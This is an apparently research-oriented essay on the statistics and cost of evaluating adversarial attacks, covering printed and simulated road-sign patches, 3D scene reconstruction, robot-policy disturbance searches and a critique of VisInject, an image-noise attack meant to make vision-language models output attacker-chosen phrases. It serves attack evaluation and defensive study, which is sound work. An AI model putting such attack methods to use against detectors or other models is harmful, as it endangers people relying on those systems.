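| Robot rollout | A simulated task or a real workspace | A complete attempt, plus a manual reset on a real robot | Inaccurate physics and cameras in simulation, few trials in reality |

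Even pasting a patch into an image takes preparation if it is to look right. Hingun and colleagues wrote software that found four reference points on each road sign and estimated its lighting, then checked the annotations by eye and corrected the wrong ones. Testing another patch then required no new annotation. They also photographed 44 pairs of signs, with and without a patch, to see which transformation best reproduced the real patch's appearance. A perspective transformation placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and scaling alone. This test confirmed the pasted patch's shape and colours, but a pasted patch can look right and still fool a detector more or less often than the real one.

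Some tests paste more crudely, putting the patch on a single synthetic picture of a sign and placing that picture on many backgrounds. This can greatly overstate the patch's success rate. The small patch's success rate against the Faster R-CNN detector was 73.1% on such images and 39.2% on real signs. Against a version of the YOLOF detector trained to resist patches, the rates were 73.4% and 12.7%. The error depends on the model, so subtracting a fixed amount from the synthetic result would not correct it.

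Differentiable renderers calculate how each point of an object's texture affects the final image, which lets a gradient attack optimise the texture. Phute and colleagues note that renderers such as Mitsuba don't support complex weather. Game engines offer rain, fog and moving cameras but no gradients, so researchers often leave a plain coloured rectangle on the simulated object and paste the pattern over it onto the rendered images. An error of a few pixels then changes the pattern from frame to frame, and the pattern doesn't respond properly to the light in the scene. ALLUDE avoids this by optimising the texture with Mitsuba and importing it into Unreal Engine, a game engine. The operating system can also affect the result, because Windows automatically converts the rendered brightness values for display, while a Linux server without a screen does so only if the user forces it.

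Printed attacks avoid rendering errors. APRICOT (Braunegg et al., 2020) is a dataset of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Anyone can test a new detector on these photographs, but testing a new patch requires printing and photographing it.

Attacks are much easier to add in simulation. PADetBench, a benchmark by Lian and colleagues, covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, or 1,104 pairs. Repeating it with printed patches would require 23 sets of photographs if all detectors were tested on the same patches, and up to 1,104 sets if the attacker optimised a separate patch for each detector.

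### The full ALLUDE grid: 2.2 million gradients

Phute and colleagues ran 100 of their 5,400 combinations, and their published settings are enough to estimate the compute for all of them. Each iteration of an attack processes four batches of ten frames. FGSM runs for one iteration, PGD and Auto-PGD for ten each, and AutoAttack for 20. A cell therefore takes 4, 40, 40 or 80 batches, depending on the optimiser, or 41 on average. If a frame-gradient pass is one forward and one backward pass for one frame, the totals are

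100 cells × 41 batches × 10 frames = 41,000 frame-gradient passes,

5,400 cells × 41 batches × 10 frames = 2,214,000 frame-gradient passes.

This slightly overstates the number of gradients, since the last quarter of AutoAttack's iterations use a random search.

The larger total is equivalent to 4.4 million single passes, less than a tenth of what AutoAttack needed for one CIFAR-10 classifier. A pass through a renderer and an object detector takes much longer than one through a small image classifier, but the number of passes is not prohibitive. Phute and colleagues report no run times or hardware, so readers cannot convert the total into days. Their description of the system suggests that other steps could take longer than the passes.

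One limit is the time spent restarting software. Unreal Engine, Mitsuba and the machine-learning library PyTorch conflict when they run in the same Linux process, so ALLUDE starts a separate process for the gradients and closes it after every iteration. At an average of 10.25 iterations per cell, the full grid needs 55,350 starts. If each start takes 30 seconds and the graphics card handles ten frame-gradient passes per second, the starts would take 461 hours and the passes 62 hours. At that pass rate, the starts would take longer in total than the passes if each start lasted more than four seconds. Keeping the process open would save most of the startup time, but Phute and colleagues close it because a clean restart avoids problems they had with the graphics card.

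Rendering adds to the total. The five camera paths have 48 to 120 frames each, with an average of 86.4. If the engine re-renders the whole path after every iteration, the full grid requires 4.8 million rendered frames, more than twice the number of frame-gradient passes. Scoring the original and altered objects requires more rendering.

Scene preparation also takes human work. Phute and colleagues moved the maps and objects of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to a newer version of Unreal Engine and removed components that no longer worked. The resulting library has 14,142 files. Adding an eleventh object to the full grid would require 221,400 more frame-gradient passes, similar to the 246,000 for a tenth weather condition. For the new object, someone would also have to choose a scene, set up five camera paths and check how the texture wraps around the surface.

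### AdvScene: embedding a patch in a reconstructed scene

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) combines photographs of a real place with free control of the camera. It reconstructs the scene by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. A renderer then projects the blobs onto an image for any camera position.

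Existing software generates the attack by optimising a flat patch in one picture, the anchor view. That picture doesn't determine how the patch should look from other viewpoints. For example, blobs floating in front of a stop sign could reproduce the anchor view perfectly and still look wrong from the side.

Yuan and Zhang's embedding method uses two groups of blobs. The first group is already on the object's surface and stays in place, but the optimiser can change its colour and opacity. These blobs are often too coarse to reproduce the patch, so the method fits a plane to the front surface and places a second group of many new blobs there. The optimiser can move and resize the new blobs, but the software pulls them back if they slide too far along the surface or away from it.

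The optimiser then minimises a weighted sum of five errors:

L = λ₁L_patch + λ₂L_keep + λ₃L_colour + λ₄L_opacity + λ₅L_surface.

L_patch measures how much the rendered patch differs from the original patch in the anchor view, the only view that defines what the patch should look like. L_keep measures unwanted changes elsewhere in that view. L_colour and L_opacity penalise colour changes and stray blobs outside the patch in other views. L_surface penalises new blobs that leave the surface.

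Yuan and Zhang tested the method with individual parts removed. The average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333 without the new blobs, and to 0.180 without changes to the existing blobs. There is less evidence that the constraints from other views matter, because removing them had little effect on the reported measures. The depth error in those views rose only from 0.124 to 0.127.

### Do the renderings predict photographs?

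Yuan and Zhang tested their attack physically in seven scenes, each with one object (three road signs, a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop). They reconstructed each scene without the patch, then printed the patch, attached it and photographed it from many positions. Each scene had about 305 images. For each photograph of the patch, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same place. The attack had to push an image classifier, a vision transformer, towards a chosen wrong label.

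They compared this with pasting, in which software warps the flat patch to fit the view and places it on a rendering of the clean scene.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
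| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the absolute difference between the rendered and photographed success rates. Over all images, agreement is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasting. These figures understate both methods' errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. When the eight combinations of distance and angle are weighted equally, the average absolute error is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for pasting, compared with 0.7 and 6.5 over all images.

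Pasting is least accurate at close range and steep angles, where it predicts a 59.9% success rate for a patch that almost never works. But it overstates success in only two of the eight rows and understates it in the other six. Beyond 3 m, its estimates are closer to the results from photographs than AdvScene's, which overstate success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that reconstruction and camera-position errors matter more when the object covers fewer pixels.

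At angles of 45° or more, the patch succeeded in 0.2% of photographs taken from under 1 m but in 66.9% of those taken from 1 to 3 m, the highest rate in the table. The mix of objects may also differ between the two distances, with more small objects at close range and more road signs further away. Success rates for each object would help separate the effect of the view from that of the object.

Similar overall rates also don't show that the same images succeed in both rendered and real tests. If the two sets of outcomes were unrelated, the overall rates could still be 46.0% and 45.3%, but about half of the individual images would have different outcomes. Researchers need image-by-image agreement to use real results to correct simulated ones.

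### The operational envelope in 87 scenes

The operational envelope is the set of conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds. Yuan and Zhang write it as

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1},

where θ is one setting of the camera, Θ is the set of all settings considered and S is 1 if the attack succeeds. A setting has nine parts: the camera's yaw, pitch and roll, its horizontal angle, elevation and distance relative to the object, its zoom, and horizontal and vertical shifts of the image.

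The study measured the envelope in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs taken around everyday objects, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo driving dataset. It varied each of the nine parts over 91 values, with three noisy versions of each value, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. Rendering all 87 scenes once takes about 214,000 views, and the study rendered each scene with and without the patch to separate the patch's effect from ordinary errors.

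This design starts from the anchor view and varies nine factors one at a time. A full factorial sweep would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ settings. The published curves show how a patch performs from further away or from the side, but not both at once.

On CO3D, patches meant to produce a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view, and their success fell sharply as the camera moved away from it. Patches that only had to cause some error, or make a detector miss the object, worked over a wider range of camera positions. Rolling the camera had little effect because the patch remained equally visible. In the Waymo scenes, the range was asymmetric because a car passes roadside signs on one side and the anchor view was not frontal. The range also differed between the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on the same scenes.

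The Waymo results deserve less confidence than the CO3D results. A camera on a car is usually more than 3 m from a road sign, and AdvScene performed worst beyond 3 m in the physical check. That check also used a classifier rather than a detector. Yuan and Zhang say they focus on the distances where agreement was strongest, but for Waymo they give distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, so readers can't tell which results fall within 3 m.

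In these experiments, patches almost never worked away from the anchor view without expectation over transformation, which optimises a patch over many random changes to the image instead of one fixed picture. Random rotations, shifts and changes of scale and perspective provided most of the benefit, while training only on blur, noise and compression provided almost none. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

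Patches rarely transferred to another scene with the same kind of object, so each scene needs its own patch. Optimising one takes up to three restarts of 5,000 steps with eight transformed images per step, or 120,000 image gradients. Testing it on 2,457 views with and without the patch takes only 4,914 forward passes, plus rendering. Because optimisation takes so much more computation than testing, the earlier formula for the optimal number of configurations gives hundreds of views per scene. But the study has only 87 scenes, so at a success rate of 50%, the standard error for a single view is about 6.5 points over the 59 CO3D scenes and 9.4 over the 28 Waymo scenes. Yuan and Zhang report no run times or hardware.

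### VIPA: 20 viewpoints and a dismantled laboratory

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), *VIPA*, is one of the few studies with published run times. Their attack projects a faint pattern onto an object. They photographed each of five setups from 18 viewpoints under five kinds of projected image, which took about 90 photographs per setup. On a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics card, reconstructing a setup took about 15 minutes and optimising the attack took 30 to 45 minutes. The optimisation ran for 30 iterations over 18 views, so each rendered view took three to five seconds, including the gradients for three classifiers.

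Han and colleagues then tested the attacks from 20 new viewpoints per setup. At each viewpoint, they projected each method's patterns in turn, waiting 0.2 seconds before each photograph. Adding a pattern therefore took almost no time, but adding a viewpoint required moving the camera, and adding a setup required repeating the whole procedure.

The attack caused a wrong label in 74.9% of trials, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier method. Each rate comes from 900 outcomes but only five setups. If the correlation ρ between outcomes from the same setup is 0.3, the standard error of the 74.9% for new setups is at least 10 points, no matter how many viewpoints are added. The comparison between methods is more precise because both methods were tested on the same setups and viewpoints.

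Han and colleagues later tested how many views the optimisation needed, but they had already dismantled the five setups and could not fully rebuild them, so they built three new ones. On these, the attack's success rate rose from 50.7% with one view to 79.3% with nine and 82.8% with twelve. Had the original scenes been simulated, they could have been reused from saved files.

### Eva-VLA: 500 candidates per search

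Researchers must run a complete rollout to find out whether a robot succeeds. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched simulated tasks for damaging object rotations, lighting and patch positions. It used CMA-ES, a gradient-free method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that do the most damage. Each search tests 500 candidates, 10 in each of 50 iterations.

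The study covers four kinds of robot policy, four task suites and three kinds of disturbance, which makes 48 combinations. Running one search for each combination would take at least 24,000 rollouts, and running a separate search for each of the ten tasks in a suite would take ten times as many. At an assumed 30 seconds per rollout, those 24,000 rollouts would take 200 hours. Liu and colleagues used a single Nvidia A800 graphics card but do not report a run time in their main text.

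The search found much more damaging conditions than random sampling did. The policy π0.5 failed 4% of undisturbed rollouts, 35% with random object rotations and 86% with optimised ones. Most of the increase came within 40 iterations, so stopping there would have shortened the search by about a fifth. The search could turn objects to any orientation, and some orientations may make a task impossible for any robot, so some of the failures may not reveal a weakness in the policy.

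Liu and colleagues also tried three tasks on a real robot arm, one for each kind of disturbance. The main text describes failures in all three but gives no failure rates, so these tests can't show how accurately the simulator predicts real performance.

All of these studies stay affordable by holding something fixed.

| Study | Scale | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | About 1,000 photographs | The printed patches, their sizes and positions |
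| Hingun and colleagues | 14,651 signs | Each sign's pose and lighting |
| PADetBench | 23 attacks, 48 detectors | The camera, which does not move during a test |
| Phute and colleagues | 100 of 5,400 combinations | One scene per object, one attack strength |
| Yuan and Zhang | 87 scenes, 2,457 views each | Lighting, weather, and all but one camera setting at a time |
| Han and colleagues | 5 setups, 20 test views each | The objects, and nearly the distance (0.63–0.75 m in the published example) |
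| Liu and colleagues | 40 tasks, 4 kinds of policy | Two of the three disturbances at a time |

### Using a few real trials to correct many simulated ones

A researcher can combine the precision of many simulated trials with the realism of a few physical ones by running some conditions both ways. Let Y be the outcome of a real trial and X the outcome of its simulated twin, with 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. The study has n such pairs and N further simulated trials. The corrected success rate is

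p̂ = Ȳₙ + λ(X̄_N − X̄ₙ),

where Ȳₙ and X̄ₙ are the real and simulated averages over the pairs and X̄_N is the average over the further simulated trials. The bracket shows whether the paired conditions happened to be easier or harder than usual, according to the simulator. The weight λ determines how much of that difference to use.

With λ = 1, this is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true measurements with many predictions. It adds the average error found in the pairs to the average from the large set of simulations. When the researcher chooses λ to minimise the variance, statisticians call the simulated outcome a control variate. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, as long as the pairs and the further trials come from the same distribution of conditions.

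If r is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, and σ_Y and σ_X are their standard deviations, the best weight is

λ = r·(σ_Y/σ_X)·N/(N + n),

and the variance is then

(σ_Y²/n)·[1 − r²·N/(N + n)].

The factor in front is the variance from the real trials alone. With very many simulated trials, the term in brackets approaches 1 − r². One hundred real trials then give the same precision as about 110 real trials without simulation if r is 0.3, 156 if r is 0.6 and 526 if r is 0.9.

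Suppose a team photographs a patch under 100 random conditions and simulates the same conditions, with these invented results:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 38 | 7 |
| Real failure | 12 | 43 |

In the 100 photographed conditions, the success rate is 45% in reality and 50% in simulation. Another 10,000 simulated conditions give a rate of 55%, which suggests that the photographed conditions were harder than average. The correlation r is 0.62 and the best weight is 0.61.

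| Method | Estimated success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials only | 45.0% | 5.0 points |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 50.0% | 4.4 points |
| Corrected, λ = 0.61 | 48.1% | 3.9 points |
| Simulation only | 55.0% | 0.5 points, plus an unknown bias |

With the best correction, the 100 real trials give an estimate as precise as about 162 would without the simulator. Estimating λ from the same pairs introduces a small bias, which is negligible here but can matter with ten or twenty pairs. If r were below about 0.5, using λ = 1 would make the result less precise than ignoring the simulator.

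The team also simulated more conditions than it needed. For λ = 1, the best ratio of simulated to real trials is (σ_X/σ_D)·√(c_real/c_sim), where σ_D is the standard deviation of Y − X, and c_real and c_sim are the costs per trial. If a real trial costs as much as 1,000 simulated ones, the ratio in this example is about 37, or about 3,700 simulated trials for 100 real ones. Money for simulations beyond that ratio is better spent on more photographs.

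For conclusions about new scenes, the sample size is the number of paired scenes, not the number of images. Suppose success rates vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 30 points, while the simulator's error varies with a standard deviation of 10. Seven real scenes alone give a standard error of 30/√7, or 11.3 points. Seven paired scenes and 87 simulated ones give √(10²/7 + 30²/87), or 5.0 points. The method's main condition is that the paired scenes are a random sample of the places being simulated. AdvScene has seven physical scenes and 87 simulated ones, but the physical scenes were not randomly selected from the CO3D and Waymo scenes, so their average simulator error may not apply to those scenes. Photographing a random subset of the places to be simulated would solve this.

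The correction also applies only to average success. A search such as Eva-VLA's picks the conditions with the worst simulated outcomes, and some of those outcomes will come from simulator errors rather than failures of the robot policy. Errors measured under random conditions are a poor guide to errors under conditions chosen this way, so the researcher has to recreate the selected conditions and test them separately.

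### Stopping real trials early

Physical trials take a lot of work, so it helps to stop as soon as the answer is clear. As with randomized smoothing, stopping early requires a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks of the results.

The classic one is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It compares two possible success rates, p₀ and p₁, by adding a number to a running total after each trial:

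ln(p₁/p₀) after a success, ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after a failure.

The total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, the researcher accepts p₁ when the total reaches ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and p₀ when it falls to −2.94.

Suppose a printed patch is a serious threat if it works in 50% of views and a minor one if it works in 20%. A sequential test adds 0.92 to its score for each success and subtracts 0.47 for each failure, so it can stop after four trials if all succeed, or after seven if all fail. On average, it takes about 14 trials if the true rate is 50% and 16 if it is 20%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 28 for the same error limits. If the true rate is around 34%, the sequential test needs about 26 trials on average and sometimes many more. The team should therefore set a maximum in advance and report the result as undecided if the test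 reaches it.

A team can compare two robot policies by running both from the same starting states and counting only the pairs of runs with different outcomes, as in McNemar's test. The sequential test then checks whether one policy does better in half of those pairs or in, say, 75% of them.

Test conditions should be drawn in random order, because photographers tend to take the close, frontal pictures first, and four successes there would stop the test before it reached any difficult angles. If the conclusion is about many objects, each trial also needs a new object. Stopping after four successes in four trials does not establish a success rate of 100%, so a team that needs the rate can use a confidence sequence or run a fixed number of trials.

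## Planning and checking a study: a worked example

To measure how often a printed patch hides a road sign from a detector, a team has to decide which conditions to include and what to count before choosing a sample size. Published tests differ widely on both. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) used one purchased stop sign and reported the share of video frames in which the attack fooled the detector. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used 18 photographs for each type of sign, taken from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at angles of up to 15°. Its signs fitted on A4 paper, and a 20-centimetre print at 1.5 metres looks as large as a 60-centimetre sign at 4.5 metres, so the test covers only close range. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) covers distances up to 30 metres. Its hiding attack worked best on a sunny day, and another of its attacks worked best at night.

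Suppose a team wants to estimate the average success rate of one fixed patch on ordinary streets. The estimand is the probability that the detector misses the patched sign in a random view of a random scene, given that it finds the clean sign in the same view. The team picks street locations at random, reconstructs them from photographs and renders the patch on the sign. For every scene, it draws new distances, angles and lighting conditions from ranges that resemble normal traffic. It must vary the lighting because Hingun and colleagues found that lighting affected their patches much more than geometry did. The team has already checked that the patch is strong, and it can later correct the rendered results with a few trials of the printed patch.

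### Three ways to spend 1,000 GPU-hours

The compute figures in this example are illustrative. The team has 1,000 GPU-hours. Each new scene takes 4 GPU-hours, and each rendered configuration takes 0.01 GPU-hours (36 seconds), which includes the same view without the patch. A pilot study gave an intra-sample correlation ρ of 0.3. The team assumes a success rate of 50%, which gives the largest standard error.

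| Scenes × configurations | Trials | Hours for scenes | Hours for rendering | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 249 × 1 | 249 | 996 | 2 | 3.2 points |
| 232 × 31 | 7,192 | 928 | 72 | 1.9 points |
| 71 × 1,000 | 71,000 | 284 | 710 | 3.3 points |

The middle plan is best because it removes most of the noise within scenes while giving up few scenes. Even if the team knew the exact success rate in every scene, differences between scenes would leave a standard error of 1.7 points with 249 scenes, 1.8 with 232 and 3.3 with 71. The first plan's error is much larger than 1.7 points because a single view gives a poor estimate of a scene's success rate. Rendering 30 more views per scene means testing only 17 fewer scenes, and it brings the error close to the 1.8-point minimum for 232 scenes. Increasing to 1,000 views means testing another 161 fewer scenes, when almost no noise within scenes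 remains to be removed.

The square-root formula for the best number of configurations, √(400 × 0.7/0.3), gives 31. Ten views on 243 scenes or 100 views on 200 scenes would be almost as precise, each with a standard error of about 2.0 points.

Exclusions are another reason to render several views of each scene. If the detector misses 20% of clean signs, as Faster R-CNN did in Hingun and colleagues' benchmark, and the misses are spread evenly over the scenes, the first plan loses 50 of its 249 scenes. Its standard error then rises to 3.5 points. The middle plan keeps about 25 usable views per scene, so its standard error hardly changes.

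The team analyses one success rate per scene. At a measured rate of 50%, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 54%. This is more than three times as wide as the interval the team would get by treating all 7,192 trials as independent.

### The worst viewpoint in each scene

Now suppose the team wants to count the scenes in which the sign disappears from at least one of 1,000 specified views. A few hundred or thousand random draws are often enough to estimate an average, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but not to find a worst case.

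The number of views the team needs depends on how rare the vulnerable ones are, which ρ alone doesn't determine. In an invented population that matches the pilot, each scene has 1,000 views. The patch works in 750 views for 40% of scenes, 500 views for another 40%, only 10 views for 10%, and none for the remaining 10%. The average success rate is 50% and ρ is about 0.3. The correct worst-case success rate is 90%, because 90% of scenes have at least one view in which the patch works.

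| Plan | Expected result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 249 scenes × 1 view | 50% | 3.2 points |
| 232 scenes × 31 views | 83% | 2.5 points |
| 142 scenes × 300 views | 90% | 2.5 points |
| 71 scenes × 1,000 views | 90% | 3.6 points |
| About 195 scenes, up to 1,000 views, stopping at the first success | 90% | 2.1 points |

The plan that was best for the average now gives a result seven points too low, because 31 random views usually miss the 10 vulnerable ones. The dense sweep finds them all but covers few scenes. Stopping at the first success does better than either, because the patch works within a few renderings in four fifths of the scenes and the team can spend its rendering time on the rest. But the trials then no longer give a usable average, as with AutoAttack, which also skips images it has already broken.

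With 300 views, the error is small in this population, but it would be large if each hard scene had one vulnerable view instead of ten. A team that cannot render all 1,000 views for every scene should therefore test all of them on a few pilot scenes before choosing a smaller number.

### Comparing two detectors

To find out which of two detectors the patch fools more often, the team should run both on the same rendered images. The second detector adds almost no compute. The sample size now depends on how much the difference between the detectors varies, so the pilot has to include both.

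Suppose the difference in success rates varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two detectors' outcomes on the same view have a correlation of 0.5 within a scene. The best design is about 84 views of each of 206 scenes, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.77 points. This design would have 80% power to detect a true difference of about 2.2 points. The original plan of 31 views of each of 232 scenes is nearly as good, with a standard error of 0.82 points. The standard error would be 2.7 points with one view per scene and 1.2 points with 1,000 views per scene. Splitting the 232 scenes between the detectors, instead of testing both on every scene, would raise the standard error of the 31-view plan to 3.7 points.

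The best number of views rises because pairing cancels much of the variation between scenes. If the detectors' outcomes were unrelated, pairing would cancel none of it and the best number would again be 31.

Separate error bars don't show this gain. If the patch hid the sign in 50% of views from one detector and 53% from the other, the intervals in the 232 × 31 plan would overlap heavily, although the paired difference would be more than three standard errors from zero. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, warns that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not differ if their confidence intervals overlap, which is sensible when readers have only the two intervals. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores.

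The Python library *evalci* can estimate the power of such a comparison by simulation. One of its inputs is also called ρ, but it is the share of items on which common difficulty links the two models' outcomes. The pilot's 0.3 describes views of the same scene, so it is not the right value for this input. For three or more detectors, the library corrects for testing every pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead starts with one joint test of all the models, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the paired t-test when there are only two.

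The patch can also bias the comparison. If the team optimised it against only the first detector, the second may look more robust than it is. In a fair test, the team optimises one patch for each detector with the same query budget and tests both detectors on both patches.

### How much depends on ρ and the cost of a scene

The next table returns to the average success rate and gives the best design for other values of ρ and other scene costs, with the same budget and rendering cost.

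| Cost of a scene | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 GPU-hours | 1,694 × 19 (0.5 points) | 2,000 × 10 (0.7 points) | 2,222 × 5 (0.9 points) |
| 4 GPU-hours | 217 × 60 (1.2 points) | 232 × 31 (1.9 points) | 240 × 16 (2.6 points) |
| 40 GPU-hours | 23 × 190 (3.4 points) | 24 × 97 (5.7 points) | 24 × 52 (8.0 points) |

A wrong guess for ρ does little harm to the design. If the team runs 232 × 31 and ρ turns out to be 0.1 or 0.6, the standard error is still within 0.03 points of the best possible. The guess matters much more for the precision the team can promise. If ρ were 0.6, a study planned for a standard error of 1.9 points would end up with 2.6, and changing the number of views could not bring it back to 1.9.

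The compute needed to build a scene has a larger effect. At 40 GPU-hours per scene, the budget covers about 24 scenes, so building them with less compute would help far more than rendering faster. The dense plan is rarely the right choice for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.3, 1,000 views per scene would be best only if each scene took about 4,300 GPU-hours to build, which is more than four times the whole budget.

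Medical statisticians use the same reasoning for trials that randomise whole clinics or other groups of patients. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) uses the same kind of budget, with one cost per group and another per participant, and also derives a square-root rule. When costs differ between groups, *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) suggests taking more subjects where each one costs less. In the road-sign study, that would mean fewer views in scenes that render slowly. The team would then have to average within each scene before averaging across scenes, or the fast scenes would count for more.

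### Checking a published design: VisInject

The same arithmetic helps in judging a finished study. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested whether faint noise in a picture can make vision-language models, which answer questions about images, produce a phrase chosen by the attacker. They chose seven phrases and three groups of models, and optimised one universal adversarial image for each of the 21 combinations. A second program turned each image into noise and added it to seven ordinary pictures, which gave 147 attacked photos. The groups contained two, three and four models, and each model answered 15 questions about every photo attacked for its group. This gives 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of responses, each with one response to the clean picture and one to the attacked version.

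The main finding of this experiment is that the attack often changes a response but rarely produces the phrase. Across all 6,615 pairs, 66.4% of responses changed, as measured by an automatic text comparison. Only 50 responses (0.76%) contained anything related to the phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. The pattern also holds for each picture, with changes in at least 65% of responses and related content in at most 1.4%.

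The 0.76% rate has almost no sampling error for the pictures and questions tested, because Liu and Lao's models always chose their most likely next word. For other pictures, it is less certain because the sample size is only seven. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute, calls the corresponding measures for test questions benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Treating the 6,615 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.0%, while using one rate for each of the seven pictures gives 0.3% to 1.2%. The rate varies even more between phrases. Two of the seven phrases account for 30 of the 50 cases and one for none, and using one rate per phrase gives an interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. None of these intervals include errors by the language model that judged the responses. In a calibration set, it missed four of nine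 partial or weak cases that another language model had found.

Liu and Lao also claim that the successful cases cluster on screenshots and documents. This claim rests on four such pictures and three natural photos, and their own counts don't support it. Related content appeared in 29 of 3,780 responses (0.77%) for the screenshots and documents and 21 of 2,835 (0.74%) for the photos. Even if all four screenshots and documents had scored higher than all three photos, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 2/35, or 0.057. Both responses with the exact phrase came from the same screenshot, phrase and model, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

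The paper reports that one model, BLIP-2, was immune, with no changed response in 2,205 pairs, but this is no evidence of robustness. According to the paper's appendix, BLIP-2 repeats the question for both the clean and the attacked picture, so it gives the same response whatever the picture contains. These pairs should have been excluded, just as the road-sign study excludes views in which the detector misses the clean sign. If the pairs were valid, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.14% on BLIP-2's failure rate. But they come from only seven pictures, and even if those were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of pictures for which this attack can affect BLIP-2 would be 35%.

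Excluding them raises the share of changed responses from 66.4% to about 99.5%, and the share with related content from 0.76% to 1.1%. It also removes an apparent trend. Liu and Lao report that the share of changed responses rose from 50.0% to 66.2% and 74.7% as they optimised against two, three and four models. BLIP-2 makes up a half, a third and a quarter of these groups, enough to explain the whole increase.

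A better design would have needed hardly any more compute. Adding the noise to a picture took seconds, while generating the responses took about 30 minutes per attacked photo. Liu and Lao could have used 147 different pictures, seven for each universal image, without generating more responses. They would have had to collect the pictures, but they could then have compared about 70 documents with about 70 photos. They published all the responses and judgements, so others can repeat these checks.

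### What a report must state

Reporting guidance already covers much of the information needed for such a check, but it is spread across several documents. Carlini and colleagues' checklist covers attacks. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* and the *Paper Checklist Guidelines* (2022) of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, cover experiments in general. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the conference's rules, but he quotes 2024 wording that is useful here, in which the conference asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, advises evaluators to balance the numbers of test items and trials against their budget, but it explicitly leaves out red teaming.

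| Item | Entry for the road-sign study | Existing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 232 scenes at random street locations | ISED asks for a description of the dataset |
| Configurations per sample | 31 views, 7,192 trials in total | The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the number of evaluation runs, but not this split |
| How the team chose them | New random distances, angles and lighting for each scene, with the ranges | Partly: NeurIPS asks how authors chose data splits and hyperparameters |
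| Aggregation rule | Average within each scene, then across scenes | Carlini and colleagues ask for the worst case per example; ISED asks how evaluators calculate the measure |
| Exclusions | Views in which the detector misses the clean sign, counted per scene | Partly: Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy |
| Unit of resampling | The scene, with all its views | Partly: the 2024 wording quoted by Recht |
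| Query budget | Steps, restarts and model passes used to optimise the patch | Carlini and colleagues ask for all attack settings |
| Compute used | 928 GPU-hours for scenes, 72 for rendering, plus the hardware | The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for run time and infrastructure |

Exclusions are easy to leave out of a report because a success rate looks complete without them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) shows one altered sign from 28 viewing angles, with a success rate of 0.96, and notes that the classifier misread even clean signs at some extreme angles. That rate could mean 27 successes in 28 views, or 22 in 23 if five views were excluded.

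The query budget matters most when readers compare attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal compute budgets and incompatible measures of success among the main reasons why published attack results are hard to compare. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports the details in only a few sentences. It gives the two step sizes, the restart counts tried (1, 5 and 10), the count kept for the main tests (5) and the method used for its intervals (a paired bootstrap or resampling whole families of models).
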